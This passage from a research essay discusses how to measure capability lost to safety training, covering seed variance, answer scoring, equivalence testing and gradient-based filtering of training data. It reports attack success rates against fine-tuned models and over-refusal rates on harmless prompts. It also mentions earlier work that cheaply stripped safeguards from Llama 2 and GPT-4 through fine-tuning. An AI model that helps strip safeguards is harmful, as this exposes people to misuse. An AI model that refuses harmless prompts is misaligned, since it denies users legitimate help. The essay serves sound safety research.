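Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. In Miller's example, DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and accounting for this tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical test programs report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. As a simple check, it describes running the whole analysis on two samples from the same model. If the analysis often finds a difference between them, its error estimates are wrong.

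More questions cannot make up for too few training runs. With $s$ runs in each arm and disagreement on a share $d$ of questions, the variance of the measured loss is approximately

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{s} + \frac{d}{n}$$

and adding questions shrinks only the second term. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains that averaging over questions removes noise that affects each question independently, such as chance in writing an answer. A training seed can make a model better or worse at many questions at once. With the variation seen in Tülu 3 70B and one run per arm, the standard error would stay near 1.9 points even on a million questions, and the study could not reliably detect a loss of less than about 5 points. Five runs per arm would bring that down to about 2.4.

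Researchers also need to check what their seeds vary. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) describes 600 runs of AI agents, covering 30 tasks with five seeds under four conditions. Those seeds repeat the agents' attempts at the tasks, so they help measure how reliably a given model performs, but not how much the result would change if someone retrained the models.

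### Scoring the answers

Every answer should go into one of five categories: correct, wrong, refused, cut off at the length limit, or unreadable because of its format. The five shares add up to 100%, so any fall in correct answers equals the combined rise in the other four. If correct answers fall from 70% to 64% while refusals rise by 1 point, cut-off answers by 3 and unreadable ones by 2, the share of wrong answers hasn't changed. A longer limit and a better scoring program might then recover most of the loss.

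Kirouane and Petrocheilos show how formatting can mislead. All 12 of their fine-tuned models seemed to have lost about 3 points on common-sense questions. The same questions, asked in a format that restricted the possible answers, produced a gain of 1.7 points instead. Singh changed only the rule that a scoring program used to find the final answer in a model's text, and one model's GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. The researchers should therefore choose the scoring program before they see any results, use it for every arm, and read a sample of the answers it rejects.

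The experiment should exclude safety scores from the capability average, because they distorted that average in Tülu 3's ablation. Lambert and colleagues did report the two separately for their largest model, whose average without safety rose from 76.3 after SFT to 80.0 at the end of training while its safety score fell from 87.7 to 86.7. The experiment should also measure over-refusal separately, using harmless prompts that look dangerous.

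The capability tests should include some that the developers never used while designing the recipe. Developers usually choose their settings with the safety data already in the mixture, which could give the Safety arm an advantage on familiar tests. Lambert and colleagues similarly set aside some tests to check whether their choices suited the familiar ones too closely.

The team should also name its main comparison and main score in advance. With 11 independent tests and no real effect, there is a 43% chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference at the usual 5% level.

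### Deciding that a loss is negligible

A small study could miss a large loss of capability, yet researchers who find no significant loss often conclude that safety training causes none. Equivalence testing avoids this mistake by requiring evidence that the difference is smaller than a margin chosen beforehand.

The usual method runs two tests, one to rule out a loss larger than the margin and the other to rule out a gain larger than the margin. The models count as equivalent if both tests succeed, which happens when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. For safety training, a developer usually needs only the test for a loss. If the true loss is zero, the margin is $m$ and the models disagree on a share $d$ of questions, an 80% chance of success requires

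$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.84)^2\,d}{m^2}$$

With 10% disagreement, the test needs about 6,200 questions for a margin of 1 point and 1,500 for a margin of 2. If the true loss were half a point, the 1-point test would need four times as many questions, because the study would have to distinguish 0.5 from 1 instead of 0 from 1. Singh uses the same formula to plan tests for both losses and gains, but the chance that both succeed is then only about 60%. Ruling out gains as well, with the same chance of success as the single test, would take about 40% more questions.

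These figures leave out variation between training runs, which the confidence interval must include. With five runs per arm and the spread seen in Tülu 3 70B, the interval would extend about 1.6 points on either side of the measured difference, so the team could not rule out a 1-point loss even if the two averages were identical. The 8B model would be a much better starting point.

The margin should reflect what a developer would care about. Removing real conversations from Tülu 3's SFT data lowered its average ability score by 1.5 points, and its developers thought those conversations worth keeping. A margin of 1 point on the average therefore seems reasonable, perhaps with 2 points for any single skill. *NOLLI* (2026), a test of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 points. Four models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but the differences were all below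 5 points, so the scores counted as equivalent. Under that margin, the 7-point loss that Huang and colleagues measured after training on long refusals might also count as negligible.

Few claims of equivalence meet this standard. Singh examined 16 published claims that compressing a model had barely affected its performance. None came with a numerical margin set in advance or with the question-by-question results needed to check the claim.

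### Tracing a loss to particular examples

If the experiment finds a loss, the developer will want to know which safety examples caused it. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) addresses the reverse problem of finding ordinary training examples that make a model less safe.

They used a small Qwen model to calculate the gradient for each of the 939,343 examples in Tülu 3's SFT data, then scored each one by how closely its gradient matched those for about 43,000 unsafe responses. A high score meant that training on the example would change the model in much the same direction as training on unsafe responses. Scoring all the examples took about an hour on eight chips. They removed the highest-scoring fifth and trained new models on the rest. As a control, they trained other models after removing a random fifth.

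The table shows how often an automated attack got each model to answer a harmful request, averaged over three seeds.

| Model | All data | Random fifth removed | Highest-scoring fifth removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 7.0% |

The random control makes this convincing because it shows that training on less data does not explain the improvement. It also shows that the filtered Llama 1B model's lower rate of over-refusal is not evidence that the filter helped. That model refused 67.1% of a set of harmless prompts, compared with 70.9% for the model trained on all the data, but removing a random fifth of the data lowered the rate further, to 61.6%.

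Capability scores mostly stayed similar, but some varied too much to support firm conclusions. The Qwen model trained on all the data averaged 52.6% on GSM8K with a standard error of 8.2 points, so the filtered version's 58.1% is weak evidence of an improvement.

A high score does not prove that an example is harmful. The method removed about 40% of the examples in two of Tülu 3's safety collections, including at least one plain refusal of an illegal request. Some of the removed examples may have scored highly because they share a topic with the unsafe responses. Reddy and colleagues call the patterns in the removed data suggestive.

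Researchers studying the safety tax could use the method in reverse, to find the safety examples whose gradients most oppose those of correct mathematics solutions. They would replace the most opposed fifth with control data and retrain. For comparison, they would train other models with a random fifth of the safety examples replaced. If only the targeted replacement restored the mathematics score, with safety unchanged, the developer would know which examples to rewrite. The method may find only some of them. When Reddy and colleagues tested whether similar gradients could predict which mathematics problems a model would newly solve after training, the predictions scored 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

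### What developers would need to release

Others could repeat the whole experiment only if a developer released the base model, the training code and settings, the data with each safety example labelled, and the checkpoints from every arm, seed and stage. Tülu 3 comes close. Its developers released the data, the code and a checkpoint from each stage, but their list of released models does not include the one trained without safety data.

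The first objection is cost. SFT for Tülu 3 8B took 32 chips for 6 hours. The two late-stage arms start from the finished General model, so six arms with five seeds each require 20 full training runs, or 5 days of SFT on those chips. SFT for the 70B model took 64 chips for 50 hours, so 20 runs would take about six weeks. Preference optimisation, reinforcement learning and the late stages would add to both figures. A large company could afford this, and some universities could afford the 8B version. Results from a small model may not hold for a large one, but a company could repeat just the two most informative arms at full size.

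Secrecy is harder to overcome, because companies treat their training data as valuable. Outsiders can't easily make up for the missing data by fine-tuning a closed model. The own-answers experiment also included GPT-4o mini, which the researchers trained through OpenAI's public service for $17 to $38 per run. Unlike the open models, it became less harmful after training, probably because OpenAI had added its own safeguards. OpenAI also flagged the researchers' account because of their test questions.

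A company could keep its data private and still publish useful results. For each arm and seed, it could release the amount of each kind of data, the training settings, and the category of every answer on the capability tests. Outsiders could then check the arithmetic and the claim of equivalence. Unless the company let an independent auditor inspect the data, they would have to trust its description.

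Models without safety training could also help people do harm. Publishing the weights of a small open model would add little to what people can already do. Earlier work cited in the own-answers study cheaply removed most of the safeguards from Llama 2 models, and another team did the same to GPT-4 with 340 examples. The danger would be greater with a company's most capable model, whose weights outsiders do not have. The company can keep the weights private, limit staff access and delete the versions without safety training after testing, because measuring the capability loss requires only their answers to harmless questions.
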